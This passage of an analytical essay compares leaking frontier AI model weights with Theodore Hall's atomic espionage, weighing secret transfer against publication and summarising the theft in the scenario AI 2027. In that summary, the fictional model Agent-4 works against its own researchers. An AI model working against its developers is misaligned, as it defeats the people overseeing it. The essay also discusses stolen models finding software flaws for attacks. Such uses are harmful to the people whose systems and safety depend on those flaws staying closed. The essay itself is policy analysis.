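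The dates support the charge somewhat. The Soviet test came less than ten months before the invasion. If spying saved the Soviets a year or two, as seems likely, then without it Stalin would have had to decide about the invasion before he had a bomb.

But Stalin had other reasons to agree. The Communist victory in China gave North Korea a powerful neighbour on its side. American troops had left South Korea in mid-1949, and in January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left Korea outside the line he said the United States would defend. The Soviet leadership had also turned Kim down on 24 September 1949, nearly four weeks after the test. This suggests that the bomb was not decisive, although Truman had announced the test only the day before, so Stalin had not yet seen how the Americans would react.

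Stalin's later conduct does not suggest that he felt safe. He would not commit Soviet ground troops, and he made Kim get Mao Zedong's approval first. By the end of 1950 the Soviet Union had perhaps five bombs and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities, while the United States had about 300. The bomb may have made Stalin a little bolder, but the change in China probably mattered more. The American monopoly had not prevented the coup in Czechoslovakia or the Soviet blockade of Berlin, so it gave the United States less control over events than either Hall or Kaufman supposed.

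### Why nuclear parity is a poor guide

The best case for Hall comes from later years, when both countries could destroy each other's cities and neither dared to attack. Such deterrence does not require equal forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, which had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory. President Kennedy still chose a naval blockade over an invasion, partly because even a few Soviet nuclear weapons could have killed millions of Americans.

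A small nuclear force can deter a large one because nobody can reliably stop every missile, and a missile that gets through does the same damage no matter how many the other side has. Deterrence depends on whether the weaker country could strike back. The first Soviet bombs deterred little because the Soviets could not yet deliver them.

The advantage from an AI model depends much more on what the other side has than the advantage from an atomic bomb does. Suppose two countries use the same model to search for flaws in each other's software and in their own. One runs seven times as many copies as the other, roughly the American advantage over China. Whichever country finds a flaw first either repairs it or attacks through it. The country with more copies runs seven of every eight, so its chance of finding any given flaw first is seven in eight.

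Consider two countries with identical weights, each with 80 flaws in its software. The larger country finds and repairs 70 of its own flaws, which leaves the smaller one ten to exploit. The larger country also finds 70 of the smaller country's flaws first and can exploit all of them, seven times as many as the smaller country can. A newer model would increase its advantage.

Real defenders would do better than this because they know their own software, and worse because they often take months to install repairs. The bigger weakness of the example is that it counts flaws as if each one added to a score, when ten may be plenty, since an intruder needs only one to shut down a power company. The smaller country can do that once its model is good enough, and the larger country's extra copies help only if they find the last few flaws in time. The same would be true of a model that could give real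 help with a biological weapon, since the person asking would need only one copy. In these uses, AI does resemble the bomb, because the weaker side's disadvantage matters little past a certain threshold.

Even so, a government that can do damage with a stolen model may not be able to deter anyone with it. A government can test a bomb publicly and still have a working design, but if it demonstrates a software flaw, the target can repair it. A government that has secretly stolen a model can also hardly threaten anyone with it without revealing the theft. It could use the model for spying or a surprise attack, but neither creates the stable standoff that people attribute to nuclear weapons.

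### A secret transfer compared with publication

A leaker can give weights to one rival state in secret or publish them to the world. These two acts have almost entirely different consequences.

| | Secret transfer to a rival state | Publication to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the weights | That government and the companies it trusts, as far as their chips allow | Anyone with suitable hardware, including criminals, researchers and defenders |
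| Whether the leader knows | Perhaps not for years | Almost at once |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Probably not, though few people hold copies | No |
| How the leader may respond | Not at all until it finds out, then with tighter secrecy, sabotage or faster development | With repairs, tighter secrecy, faster development or a wider release of its own |

A leader that doesn't know its model's weights have leaked will plan as if it still had its lead. It might spend months testing its next model because it thinks it has time. That may be good for safety, since a close race pushes developers to cut corners only if they know it is close. But the leader will also leave flaws in its software unrepaired because it doesn't know an attacker has the model. Once it finds out, it has reason to hurry and to assume that other thefts have gone unnoticed.

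A government that alone holds a stolen model has good reason to guard it and could agree to stop using it, though nobody could prove that it had destroyed every copy. Once the model is published, there is nobody to make such an agreement with. When LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown notices to some websites, but the model stayed in circulation.

Publication also weakens the argument for restricting access to the original model. If someone had published the weights of Mythos Preview in the first week of Anthropic's restricted release, attackers would have had the model and most defenders would not have had permission to use it. The obvious response would have been to give every defender access quickly. A developer that discovers a secret transfer has a weaker reason to widen access, because it would be giving the model to many new users to protect against one.

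### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines a secret theft and its consequences in more detail than any other published work. The month-by-month story draws on existing trends and about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain leads in the United States and the fictional DeepCent leads in China. The story makes clear which assumptions its outcome depends on, though it cannot show what a real theft would do.

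In January 2027 OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-2, which triples the pace at which the company improves its methods. OpenBrain keeps the model for its own use. In February China steals the weights. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the theft, and company leaders tell the White House. The President adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI compute to a guarded site cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

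In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft and two months behind by August. But it is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

China's lag shrinks in calendar time but grows when measured in research. Being six months behind a company working at twice the normal speed means being behind by about a year of ordinary work on methods. OpenBrain works at ten times normal speed in June and 25 times in August, so a two-month lag then represents roughly two to four years of ordinary work. China's models therefore end up further behind in what they can do, although the gap would presumably be even larger without the theft.

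The smaller lead also makes OpenBrain's managers less willing to slow down. In the autumn, its researchers find signs that the latest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and ask the company to stop using it. Managers object that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it does not. If a real leak left a developer with such a small lead, the most important effect might be that the developer became less cautious.

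China's leaders in the scenario expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one they may be unable to steal. In an online discussion after publication, one of the scenario's authors agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said the decision whether to include one had been a toss-up. The scenario has only one theft mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another much harder, and because China, only two or three months behind, had less to gain from it.

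A researcher who commented on a draft of AI 2027 guessed that China would probably have stolen at least part of a later model too, because he had become less confident in OpenBrain's main defence. AI 2027 also assumes that the two countries' attempts at sabotage would roughly cancel out, but calls this quite uncertain. If attackers had the advantage, both projects could slow down a great deal.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the American government to learn of the theft within a month. He also reports that security professionals at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend workshops on AI security may worry about it more than most of their profession, but their view is some support from outside the group. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story on the blog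 of the same team, the AI Futures Project, also has China steal Agent-2, but it shares the original's premises and so adds no independent support.

The scenario's dates have also slipped. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated in April that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario places the theft 22 months after its publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that becomes about 34 months, which would put the theft in early 2028.

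### Would a leak break up concentrated power?

The argument for leaking starts from the premise that it is dangerous to leave a very capable model with a few people. In *AI 2027*, the only Americans who know what Agent-2 can do are its immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials. America's allies know almost nothing. If the model could give its owners a decisive military or economic advantage, nobody outside that circle could check how they used it. In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the related argument that companies should publish their own models to keep power from concentrating in a few firms.

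A monopoly can also be dangerous because it can provoke attacks. AI Frontiers points out that if an American project promised unprecedented leverage over other countries, those countries would see nearly any effort to infiltrate or disrupt it as justified. Someone who shared the model might hope to remove the reason for such attacks.

The argument against leaking is that the new holders may be worse than the old ones. They could include governments that would use the model to watch their own citizens, and after publication they would include criminals. None would have to keep the developer's safeguards. In *AI 2027*, officials think terrorists who obtained the weights of a later model, Agent-3-mini, would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The same model is safe enough to sell to the public while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers.

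Opponents add that a leak mostly helps whoever already owns chips. We can test this with the scenario's figures for August 2027. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, other American companies have 50 percent, China has 10 percent, and everyone else has the remaining 20 percent. If everyone who has a model runs it on all their chips, each group's share of the model's total use is as follows.

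| Who has the model | OpenBrain | Other American companies | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenBrain and China, after a secret transfer | 67% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Everyone, after publication | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Publication breaks up one company's control far more than a secret transfer does. But most of what OpenBrain loses goes to other large American companies, and the United States still accounts for 70 percent of the model's use. China's share is more than three times as high after a secret transfer as after publication, so a rival government should want the weights for itself and would have little reason to publish them.

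A criminal group's share would round to zero in the table, but one copy of the model may be all it needs. Small users also gain in ways the shares don't measure. A university or a small country with a tiny fraction of the world's chips might still benefit from studying the model, checking the developer's claims about it and running it without permission.

The effect of a leak depends on what people can already download. At least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security. A leaked model adds only the abilities those models lack. The more it adds, the more publishing it both breaks up power and arms people. A leaker therefore cannot usually choose a model powerful enough to break a dangerous monopoly and also harmless enough to give to everyone. The exception would be a model whose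 monopoly-creating abilities differ from those that criminals want, which might sometimes exist. A model that was excellent at AI research but had learned little biology would be safer to publish, although any model that good at research is likely to write good attack software too.

A leak can also concentrate control further. Dean predicts that about 2,000 employees at the leading American company will have access to its most important research secrets in 2026. He expects this to fall to about 200 and then 100 during 2027, partly because of the theft and partly because AI takes over more of the research. In the scenario, the government also requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses people who sympathise with AI safety because they might become whistleblowers. Fewer people then know what the most powerful models can do. The United States responded similarly to the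 Soviet bomb, with a larger weapons programme and a harsher search for disloyal scientists.

### Hall's reasoning applied to weights

Hall wanted to help one rival because he assumed that a second power with the bomb would balance the first. A secret transfer of weights gives a rival the same model, but not the ability to run as many copies, and the model soon goes out of date. To maintain a balance, the leaker would have to keep delivering new models or the methods for making them, whereas Hall had to pass on the idea of implosion only once. The information he passed on also became a deterrent only after the Soviets had tested a bomb and learned to deliver it, but a stolen model is useful to its recipient mainly while the theft stays secret.

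The transfer makes more sense if the leader is close to an overwhelming advantage and the rival would use the model only to defend itself. But a leaker inside one company is badly placed to judge a foreign government's intentions. Hall misjudged the Soviet Union even though he was unusually clever and had thought about the question.

Publication fits his reasoning from the 1990s better, because it does not require trust in any particular government. It also avoids putting a rival state ahead of everyone except the original developer. But nuclear deterrence depended on having a small number of known opponents, and publication removes that condition. A government can threaten to retaliate against another government, but it may never find out which of a million downloads an attacker used.

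Publishing the bomb's secrets would have been less dangerous in this respect than publishing model weights. If Hall had printed the principle of implosion in a newspaper in 1945, no criminal could have used it without plutonium, whereas a criminal with published weights would need only a server. Publication would mainly have benefited the Soviet Union, which got the principle anyway, and Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb.

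Hall's original plan, to reveal only that the project existed, is easier to apply to AI. In 1944, Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets the same thing officially, hoping to prevent an arms race. An AI company's employee could reveal what a secret model can do, or that it has failed safety tests, without giving anyone the weights. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower does this by passing the researchers' warning about Agent-4 to *The New York Times*. The public learns that the model exists without anyone outside getting a copy. Congress issues subpoenas, other countries demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee the company. The committee still has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent, helped by the model it stole, is two months behind.
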